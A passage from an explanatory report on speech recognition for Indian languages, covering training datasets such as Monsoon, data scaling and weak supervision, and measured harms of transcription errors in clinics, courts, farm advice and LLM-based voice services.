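| Garo | Tibeto-Burman | 9.5% | 69.4% | 64 |
| Mizo | Tibeto-Burman | 25.3% | 39.2% | 21 |
| Bhojpuri | Indo-Aryan | 34.8% | 45.0% | 125 |
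| Tulu | Dravidian | 57.3% | 75.5% | 7 |
| Kokborok | Tibeto-Burman | 68.2% | 87.8% | 38 |
| Nyishi | Tibeto-Burman | 93.9% | 90.7% | 8 |

SraVaani's median error rate was about 51% across the 32 varieties with at least six minutes of test speech, so it gets about half the words wrong in a typical variety. Its transcripts might be good enough for finding recordings on a particular subject, but not for captions.

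Garo's score is surprisingly good. The paper attributes this to help from related languages with more data, but Kokborok, a close relative of Garo, did very badly. The more obvious difference is that Garo had 10 to 100 hours of transcribed speech and Kokborok had 1 to 10. For the 24 varieties with less than an hour, more transcription would probably improve accuracy more than a more sophisticated model would.

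### Monsoon: five rounds of checking

Monsoon is a method for collecting conversations, developed at the company Voice Arena. Its authors also worked on the Voice of India benchmark, which collects speech in a similar way. The recordings gathered with Monsoon cover 50 languages, and the Monsoon paper analyses seven of them.

| Language | Transcribed hours | Speakers | Districts | Share of speech from women |
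|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3,611 | 13,731 | 781 | 37% |
| Gujarati | 3,544 | 5,568 | 106 | 40% |
| Bengali | 3,500 | 4,863 | 127 | 62% |
| Marathi | 3,500 | 5,329 | 111 | 57% |
| Telugu | 3,500 | 6,068 | 134 | 53% |
| Tamil | 3,488 | 3,452 | 95 | 58% |
| Kashmiri | 3,330 | 2,936 | 31 | 19% |

Contributors receive payment, though the paper doesn't give the amount. They give informed consent and grant the right to distribute their speech and train models on it.

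The platform connects two people, usually strangers, who talk for 10 to 20 minutes on their own phones. A language model writes the topics and native speakers revise them. Each topic has five parts that appear one after another, and the parts must lead people to mention numbers and real places, shops or products. This structure addresses a problem from the IndicVoices team's pilots, where strangers on a call exchanged pleasantries and then ran out of things to say.

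Software removes recordings that are in the wrong language or contain music. A fine-tuned Whisper model drafts the transcripts, and people correct them in five rounds, with one person editing and another verifying in each. They check the draft against the audio in the first round, and deal with unclear pronunciation, switches between languages, names and spelling in later rounds. An in-house team then checks a sample of each transcriber's work and uses that person's transcripts only if at least 98% of the sample is right.

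Finally, the developers choose which recordings to keep. They give each clip a score,

*s* = (1/*n*) × (1/*f*₁ + 1/*f*₂ + … + 1/*f*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of words and each *f* is how often that word occurs in the whole pool. A two-word clip whose words occur 1,000 times and 10 times scores (0.001 + 0.1)/2, or about 0.05. If both words occur 1,000 times, it scores 0.001. Clips full of greetings and "hmm" drop to the bottom.

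This selection discards most of the recorded audio. According to the paper, about 67% of recordings survive the checks, and each finished corpus comes from a verified pool about ten times its size. Taken literally, these figures mean that 3,500 hours of Tamil required about 35,000 verified hours and about 52,000 recorded hours, more than twice the size of IndicVoices in all 22 languages.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned Whisper models on IndicVoices, which neither they nor their company collected. They scored the transcripts with Sarvam AI's LLM-WER, which they call semantic WER, using Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. The table gives averages for six languages, excluding Kashmiri because the other systems don't support it.

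| System (September 2026) | Average semantic WER |
|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 11.8% |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned on Monsoon | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 17.4% |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 25.9% |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 49.0% |

Whisper medium, a 2022 model half the size of the largest Whisper model, beat four of the five commercial systems after training on new data. In Bengali, its error rate fell from 91.5% to 10.0%. Part of that drop probably came from learning to write Bengali in the Bengali script, which the original model often failed to do.

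Monsoon-trained models also did well on Voice of India, but that result is weaker evidence than the one on IndicVoices. Voice of India uses the same kind of paired phone conversations on assigned topics as Monsoon and similarly favors rare words, although the paper calls it independently collected.

Outside developers can't easily repeat any of this. Voice Arena offers a 10-hour sample of each language on request, while IndicVoices, Vaani and Shrutilipi are free to download.

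### A million hours of machine-labelled speech

Sarvam AI trained Saaras v3, and Bodhan AI trained Indic-Transcribe, on far more audio. Each company reports using about a million hours or more, much of it transcribed by machine. A million hours is about ninety times the transcribed part of IndicVoices.

Weak supervision means training on labels that nobody has carefully checked. The labels can be captions from the internet, as in the first version of Whisper, or scripts matched to broadcasts, as in Shrutilipi. An existing recogniser can also transcribe new audio to train another model. Weak supervision is attractive because it costs less than manual transcription. IndicVoices employed about 700 people to transcribe its recordings and had still finished less than half by the end of 2025.

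The mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern. If a program cuts a clip slightly too early, the transcript has an extra word, but it is a different word each time, so over thousands of clips the model still learns which sounds go with which words. But if the existing recogniser always turns Bhojpuri into similar-sounding Hindi, the new model learns that error, and more data only reinforces it. The same would happen with Urdu written in Devanagari.

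A developer can filter training data by running several recognisers and keeping only the clips on which their transcripts match. This helps, but the transcripts will match most often on clear, standard speech, so the filter tends to remove the dialects and noisy calls that the new model most needs to learn. A sample of human transcripts from each region would show whether this had happened.

The approach can evidently work, since the two companies' models led the August 2026 ranking on Voice of India. But it's unclear from that ranking how much of their lead came from the machine-labelled speech, because the models also differ from their rivals in design and in the human transcripts used to train them. On the public test sets, SraVaani had a lower average WER than Saaras v3 after training on about a thirtieth as much labelled speech, though those test sets favoured SraVaani.

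### Quantity, careful transcripts or the right kind of speech?

Monsoon's experiments allow a rough comparison of these explanations. To measure the effect of the amount of data, Monsoon trained Whisper medium on 1,000 hours, 2,000 hours and all of the roughly 3,500 hours in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, keeping everything else the same.

The rule from Whisper's original training data is that errors halve with every sixteenfold increase in hours. For an increase from 1,000 to 3,500 hours, it predicts that the error rate will be multiplied by

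(3,500 / 1,000)^(−1/4) = 0.73

which is a 27% drop. The measured drop was 21 to 25% on the Vistaar tests, which are mostly read speech, but only 11 to 14% on IndicVoices. If errors on IndicVoices kept falling at that slower rate, halving them would take at least 300 times as much data instead of 16.

The rule likely fails here because it came from comparing languages, many of which had very little data, while these models started with 1,000 hours. Some of the remaining errors may also come from unclear audio or faulty reference transcripts, which training cannot fix. Error rates were still falling at 3,500 hours, so more data would slowly improve accuracy.

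To measure the effect of careful processing, the researchers gave conversations collected in the same way only a language check and one round of transcription. With 1,000 hours of each kind of data, models trained on the fully processed data made 10 to 39% fewer errors. In Telugu, the reduction was close to 40% on both IndicVoices and the Vistaar tests.

At this scale, better processing helped about as much as 3.5 times the data, and far more in Telugu. The gain may not come from careful transcripts alone, because the fully processed data also went through the selection step, which favours rare words and drops filler. Testing a version with five rounds of correction and no selection would separate the two effects and help anyone deciding whether to pay for the extra rounds.

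The Shrutilipi and Monsoon results are compatible, even though the larger, messier version of Shrutilipi worked better than the strict one. Shrutilipi's full version had about twice as many hours as the strict one, whereas the Monsoon comparison kept the hours equal. Mistakes at the edges of a radio clip are also probably less harmful than words misheard or spelled inconsistently throughout a conversation.

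A comparison with IndicWhisper, which is also a fine-tuned Whisper medium, shows the effect of matching the kind of speech. Its developers trained it on about 10,700 hours from public datasets, mostly of people reading. IndicWhisper and the Monsoon model were about equally accurate in most languages on the Vistaar tests. On IndicVoices and Voice of India, IndicWhisper's error rate was above 32% in every language and the Monsoon model's was below 17%, a gap of at least 20 points each time.

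By those figures, the Monsoon model made at least 54% fewer errors than IndicWhisper on unscripted speech. IndicWhisper had less data per language, about 900 hours on average, and less carefully checked transcripts. But the largest gains measured for data quantity (14%) and processing (39%) would together cut errors by only 48%, and the expected cut in most languages would be much smaller. Differences in quantity and processing also don't explain why the two models were so close on read speech. The kind of speech therefore most likely explains much of the gap.

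SraVaani's developers had already trained it on thousands of hours of speech in the larger languages, including public conversational data. Further training on Monsoon still cut its errors on IndicVoices by 13 to 28% in four languages, while its error rates on Hindi read speech rose by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Training settings also affect accuracy. *Vividh-ASR* found studio-bias, the weakness on spontaneous speech described earlier, even in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but it argues that this is "not a data problem alone". Most of its improvement came from raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. *Vividh-ASR* reports that with this change alone, Whisper beat existing public Hindi and Malayalam models on every type of recording tested. Starting with easy recordings and moving on to harder ones, a common approach, gave no benefit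 and often made results worse.

The learning rate in that study was 0.0002, twenty times the rate that the Monsoon researchers used. IndicWhisper's training settings differed from both, so some of its errors on conversational speech may have come from the settings rather than the speech. Retraining it on the same public data with the higher rate would test this, and would cost much less than recording another thousand hours.

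## What recognition errors do to the people who use these systems

In August 2026, Microsoft's recogniser got 16.7% of the words for "not" and "no" wrong on the Voice of India phone conversations. More than a third of those errors left the word out of the transcript. An average error rate does not show these omissions, which can turn a refusal into an agreement. Errors like these are well documented, but there is much less evidence of how they affect patients, witnesses or farmers.

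### Sentences that lose their "not"

Josh Talks gives this Hindi example from the benchmark.

| | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | उनके ध्यान थोड़ा भी नहीं दे पाते है | "they cannot give them even a little attention" |
| Microsoft | उन पे ध्यान थोड़ा भी दे पाता है | "they can give them a little attention" |

The recogniser dropped नहीं (*nahīṁ*, "not"). It also wrote the first word as two words and changed the ending of पाते, so there are four errors in eight words and the plain word error rate (WER) is 50%. If it had dropped only नहीं, the WER would have been 12.5%, and the meaning would still have been reversed. A careful Hindi reader might suspect a mistake because थोड़ा भी ("even a little") usually goes with a negative, but most sentences don't contain such a clue.

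The table shows how seven systems handled 45,008 negations in eight languages.

| System | Negation missing | Negation replaced by another word |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.98% | 10.76% |
| IndicConformer | 3.94% | 7.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.08% | 8.36% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 2.22% | 6.21% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.52% | 5.44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.13% | 4.79% |
| Sarvam Audio | 1.03% | 3.85% |

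Some of these errors don't reverse the meaning of a sentence. The count includes the Marathi word ना (*nā*), which speakers often add to the end of a statement to mean "right?". In one of the published Malayalam clips, the speaker says "no" only to change what they were saying ("no, a writer comes along"), so losing the word does little harm. The share of negations whose loss reversed the meaning is therefore below 16.7%, but the report doesn't give it.

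Unclear speech explains some of the missing words, but around two in five of the negations that Microsoft's system left out seem to have been clear enough for most systems. It left out about 2,690 negations, and in 1,107 cases at least five of the six other systems transcribed the word from the same recording. The two counts may cover slightly different clips.

### Times and numbers that nobody said

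Many recognisers have a formatting step that turns spoken numbers into digits, so "two thirty" becomes 2:30. Microsoft's system often writes a clock time from words that don't state a time.

| Spoken | Language | Meaning | Microsoft's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| सात आठ बजे | Hindi | "seven or eight o'clock" | 7:08 |
| একটা গ্রামে | Bengali | "in a village" | 1:00 |
| ஒரு நிமிடம் | Tamil | "a minute" | 1:00 |
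| بارہ تیرہ گھنٹہ | Urdu | "twelve or thirteen hours" | 12:13 |

Josh Talks reports that one system invented a clock time in 3,290 of the 154,555 clips in which nobody mentioned a time. Elsewhere it gives the number as 3,244. The difference of 46 matches the number of clips in which someone mentioned a time and the system wrote the wrong one, so the higher number probably includes those. The six other systems in the main comparison never invented a clock time.

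Microsoft's system also turned ordinary words into digits 6,028 times, compared with 4 times for the other six systems combined. Many of these errors are nearly harmless, such as writing the Malayalam word for "a" as 1. Others are confusing, such as writing the Urdu word for "better" as 72 (83 times) and the word for "that same" as 80 (159 times).

Josh Talks attributes the Urdu errors to mishearing, but the recogniser may have written the right word, which the formatting step then converted to a number. "Better" (*behtar*) and "seventy-two" (*bahattar*) are usually both spelled بہتر, and "that same" and "eighty" also share a usual spelling. If formatting is the cause, Microsoft could fix these errors without improving its recognition of Urdu.

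An appointment system that received 7:08 might book the wrong time, and a summary of a complaint might contain a number the customer never gave. These harms are plausible but not measured. The speakers in the benchmark were chatting for a recording and didn't rely on the transcript.

### Psychiatric interviews

Tests on medical conversations show more directly how systems perform in a use where errors could matter. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight systems on 162 recordings of patients talking to doctors or therapists at a psychiatric and neurological hospital. Of these, 54 were in English, 58 in Hindi and 50 in Kannada. The median length across all the recordings was 33 minutes. Staff recorded the conversations on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms.

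| System (2025) | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 40.2% | 48.1% | 90.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Omnilingual ASR | 58.6% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| Vaani Whisper | not tested | 43.6% | 75.4% |
| IndicWhisper | not tested | 70.3% | 97.1% |

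Google's system typically left out 84% of the Kannada words and 76% of the Hindi ones. A psychiatrist would notice at once that most of an interview was missing. Gemini's errors are more likely to go unnoticed, because the text around them is mostly correct. The study used plain word error rate, so some of the counted errors may be valid spellings, especially in Kannada, where merged words are common.

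The study compared patients with clinicians only for Sarvam's system. The median WER was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for clinicians. The gap was about ten points in Hindi and Kannada but less than three in English. In Hindi, both groups had higher error rates than the 39.0% for whole recordings, so splitting the transcript by speaker probably added errors. There were only seven clinicians, and their voices may not be typical.

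Patients' speech is harder to transcribe partly because they give short answers and break off sentences. In one published exchange, a doctor asks a patient to rate how important something is from 0 to 10, and the patient replies "umm 10". If the recogniser misses that reply, the transcript lacks the answer to a clinical question.

Sarvam's system also had a higher error rate for patients without a degree (43.2%) than for graduates (37.6%). Much of this gap may come from the language of the interview. Eighteen patients in the Kannada recordings had only a primary education, compared with none in the English recordings. Within the English recordings, the error rate was slightly lower for people without a degree.

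Kumar and colleagues warn that medical jargon may cause errors, but they don't report how often the systems got drug names, doses or diagnoses wrong. They also kept place names and dates in the recordings to see whether these caused more errors, but give no result.

Recognition errors pose a further problem in psychiatry because the way a patient speaks can be a symptom. Some people with schizophrenia invent words, and a recogniser that replaced an invented word with a real one would make the patient seem more coherent. The study didn't test for this, and it didn't examine whether any transcript changed a diagnosis or treatment.

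### Witness statements in court

Courts already use speech recognition for official records. The Kerala High Court ordered every court in the state to use a transcription tool called Adalat AI for witness statements from 1 November 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). Previously, judges wrote or dictated the statements, or a typist typed them. The order followed a pilot in four courts in Ernakulam district. It requires an official in each district to report every month on how the courts recorded statements, but the reports don't have to include error rates.

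Kerala's policy on AI requires judicial officers to check every transcript. Rizwan (2025) interviewed Leah Verghese of DAKSH, an organisation that studies the courts, for *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?* Verghese had earlier warned, using a hypothetical example, that a recogniser might turn a claimant's name, "Noel", into "no".

The published evidence on accuracy in court is mostly anecdotal. ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing* reports that early trials of the tool in Malayalam produced transcripts full of errors, and that Kerala approved it after an update. The article also quotes the company's chief legal officer, who says the tool was 95% accurate when sceptical judges in Karnataka tried to confuse it by talking fast.

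*Vividh-ASR*, Adalat AI's own research paper, reports a WER of 39.6% overall and 46.1% on spontaneous speech for its best public Malayalam model. Its best public Hindi model has an overall WER of 15.7%. The courts use a different product with added legal vocabulary, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of court transcripts. They do suggest that Malayalam, Kerala's language, is much harder for this technology than Hindi.

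Adalat AI also describes how testimony could go missing. Whisper can produce at most 448 pieces of text for each 30-second segment of audio, and spontaneous speech in an Indian language often needs more. Common software for running Whisper may then cut off the transcript. The company says its own software avoids this by dividing the audio differently.

The alternative to a flawed transcript is often a poor handwritten record. ThePrint interviewed a judge in Patna who had no stenographer and wrote down testimony by hand. Another judge phoned him several times a day to ask what he had written in his notes the previous year. With the speech recognition tool, he says, he finishes eight cases a day instead of four. This is one person's account, but it shows why a judge might prefer correcting a draft to writing by hand.

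Courts differ in how well they check these drafts. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's *AI for Justice* (2026) describes a pilot court in Delhi that tells lawyers and litigants about the software. A stenographer there checks the transcript, and both the witness and the judge sign it. The Supreme Court uses a service called TERES, including its human checking. Karnataka uses TERES without the human checking, though court staff may still correct the text.

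A signature is a weak safeguard if the witness can't read the transcript and nobody reads it back. A witness checking from memory may also miss a wrong word that fits the sentence. Because the tool saves the audio, courts could measure these errors by having a random sample of statements transcribed again from the recordings and counting how many names, dates, numbers and denials differ from the signed version.

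DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that many court pilots had no clear goals, end dates or measures of success, so the courts can't tell whether the tools have made their work more accurate or efficient. None of these accounts describes a case that was decided by a recognition error. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has since published its first draft rules on AI in courts, which emphasise human oversight.

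Using speech recognition for judges' dictation is probably safer than using it to record witnesses, because a judge who has just dictated a sentence knows what it should say and can correct it on the screen. IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026) reports that the government has developed Digital Courts 2.1, which lets judges dictate orders and judgments.

### Questions from farmers

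Farmer.Chat is an advice service run by Digital Green. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tests ten recognisers on 10,934 voice queries to the service from farmers and the advisers who work with them, recorded between June 2024 and February 2025. The lowest error rates were 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia.

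The researchers also devised a weighted error rate in which important farming terms count for more:

weighted error rate = total weight of the wrong words / total weight of the reference words

In the weighted error rate, words for crops, pests and farming practices have a weight of 4, and ordinary words have a weight of 1. Suppose a farmer asks गेहूं में कौन सी दवा डालें (*gehūṁ meṁ kaun sī davā ḍāleṁ*, "which pesticide should I put on the wheat?"). If "wheat" and "pesticide" each have a weight of 4 and the other four words each have a weight of 1, the total is 12. Mistaking "wheat" for गांव (*gāṁv*, "village"), an error that occurred in the study, would give a plain WER of 1/6, or 16.7%, and a weighted rate of 4/12, or 33.3%. An error in में ("in" or "on") would give the same WER but a weighted rate of 1/12, or 8.3%.

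Weighting the words changes which system looks best.

| System and language | WER | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text, Hindi | 16.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hindi | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Sarvam, Odia | 35.8% | 43.3% |
| Sarvam, Telugu | 46.5% | 32.5% |

In Hindi, Google's system made fewer errors than Gemini overall but was worse at the words that matter most to a farmer. Some errors in these terms are harmless. The recognisers transcribed *makka* as *makai* 124 times, but both words mean maize. They also transcribed *dava* ("medicine" or "pesticide") as *dabav* ("pressure") 200 times, which is much more likely to spoil a question.

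Bystanders' speech also caused many errors. Gemini's WER on the Hindi recordings was 53.5% when it transcribed everyone, and 18.5% when the researchers kept only the main speaker. A service that used the full transcript might try to answer the farmer's question mixed with other people's conversation.

Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that current systems aren't accurate enough for reliable use in farm advice. They point out that a wrong pesticide name or dose could damage a crop or someone's health. They measured recognition errors in farmers' questions but didn't track what advice the farmers received or used.

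### When a language model uses the transcript

Many voice services pass the transcript to a language model, which answers the question or carries out the request. The model can sometimes correct recognition errors. An error may have no effect if it produces a phrase that makes no sense and the rest of the sentence allows only one sensible correction. But if the error produces another sensible question, nothing in the transcript indicates a mistake.

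*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested how recognition errors affect question answering, using 2,001 spoken Telugu questions from quiz videos. One question was *tāmara vēṭi valla kalugutundi?* ("What causes ringworm?"). The recogniser transcribed it as *sāmar vēṭa valla kalugutundi?* (roughly, "Is Samar caused by hunting?"). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "fungus" when given the correct text and "heat" when given the transcript.

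Someone reading the transcript could see that it made no sense, but someone using a voice service normally gets only the answer. "Heat" is a plausible cause of a skin problem, so the language model's answer hides the recognition error. The service could reduce this risk by repeating the question back to the user before answering it.

The table shows the average score of Gemini's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Another run of Gemini scored them, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of Telugu speakers.

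| Input to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| Transcript from a fine-tuned Seamless model | 3.40 |
| Original audio | 3.28 |
| Transcript from IndicWhisper | 3.09 |
| Transcripts machine-translated into English | 2.44 to 2.80 |

The Seamless transcripts had a WER of about 30%, yet 83.3% of the answers got the same score as with the correct text. That figure includes questions that Gemini couldn't answer either way. Another 11.9% scored worse and 4.8% scored better. Recognition errors are unlikely to improve an answer, so the better scores probably reflect random variation in the answers or the scoring. The net loss of about 7 percentage points is therefore a fairer estimate of the harm than 11.9%.

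Each further processing step can add errors. Machine translation of the correct Telugu text into English lowered the score to 2.74 with one system, a larger drop than recognition errors caused.

A better language model may not solve the problem. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that recognition errors reduced accuracy by similar amounts in several language models, even though some models were much better at answering questions. Warning the models that the transcript might contain errors barely helped, with the share of exact answers rising from 68.4% to 69.0% for one model and falling from 51.6% to 48.2% for another. The study suggests that using the audio directly can avoid some of the loss. In the Telugu test, however, Gemini did better with the Seamless transcripts than with the audio, so the best method probably depends on how good the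 recogniser is.

A recognition error can make an automated agent take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tested agents that carry out spoken requests by calling other software. In Indian languages other than Hindi, replacing Whisper's transcripts with the correct text improved the accuracy of these calls by at least 24% on average. Using IndicConformer instead of Whisper recovered about 40 to 55% of the lost accuracy in most languages. These were test tasks, so the results don't show how often agents order or cancel the wrong thing for real customers.

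### Captions and public announcements

People who depend on captions can't always check them against the sound. Rai and colleagues found a median error rate of around 14% in YouTube's captions for Indian university lectures, but they didn't test how much students understood. A student can often recover a garbled technical term from the slides, unless the lecturer only says it aloud.

People have less time to recover from a recognition error when the speech is a public announcement. In the railway test described earlier, captions from Whisper large-v3 would have failed to give a deaf passenger the correct train number more than a third of the time. The passenger might still have caught the train with help from the departure boards or other people.

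For a welfare office or bank that answers calls by machine, the most useful figure is the share of callers who finish what they called to do.

### Repeating, switching language and giving up

A judge can see the transcript on a screen and correct it, but a caller usually learns of an error only when the system gives the wrong reply, and then has to say the same thing another way. Error rates give some idea of which alternatives are likely to work, but they don't measure how often people use them.

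Repeating a word helps when errors are random. If a system misses a word 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, it misses the word twice in a row only 1% of the time. But Josh Talks found 2,310 words that Microsoft's system got wrong more than 40% of the time and the best competitor got wrong less than 10% of the time. Microsoft's system gets the Urdu word for "that same" wrong 95% of the time, so three independent attempts would all fail 86% of the time.

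Speaking slowly or giving one-word answers may also fail, because recognisers did worse on slow speech and very short clips in the Voice of India tests. A full sentence such as "I want a ticket to Gorakhpur" may work better than "Gorakhpur" alone.

A Bhojpuri speaker might switch to standard Hindi, in which most systems make far fewer errors. This helps only people who speak Hindi comfortably, and an unfamiliar accent could reduce the benefit. Switching to English has similar limits, and Microsoft's system was particularly bad at recognizing English words in Indian-language speech.

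Changing the language of a question can also change its meaning. In *VākQA*, Gemini correctly named Aryabhata when a written Telugu question asked for "our country's first satellite". Asked the same question in English, it answered "Sputnik", apparently because nothing in the English text pointed to India. Across all questions, the English version scored worse in 18.8% of cases and better in 16.5%, so the overall difference was small.

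Other callers may ask a relative to speak for them, press a key for a human operator or hang up. A company that measures accuracy only on completed calls will miss the people who gave up, and its figures may look better as more people give up. To find out how many people its voice service fails, the company would have to follow up abandoned calls and record which language each caller first tried to use.
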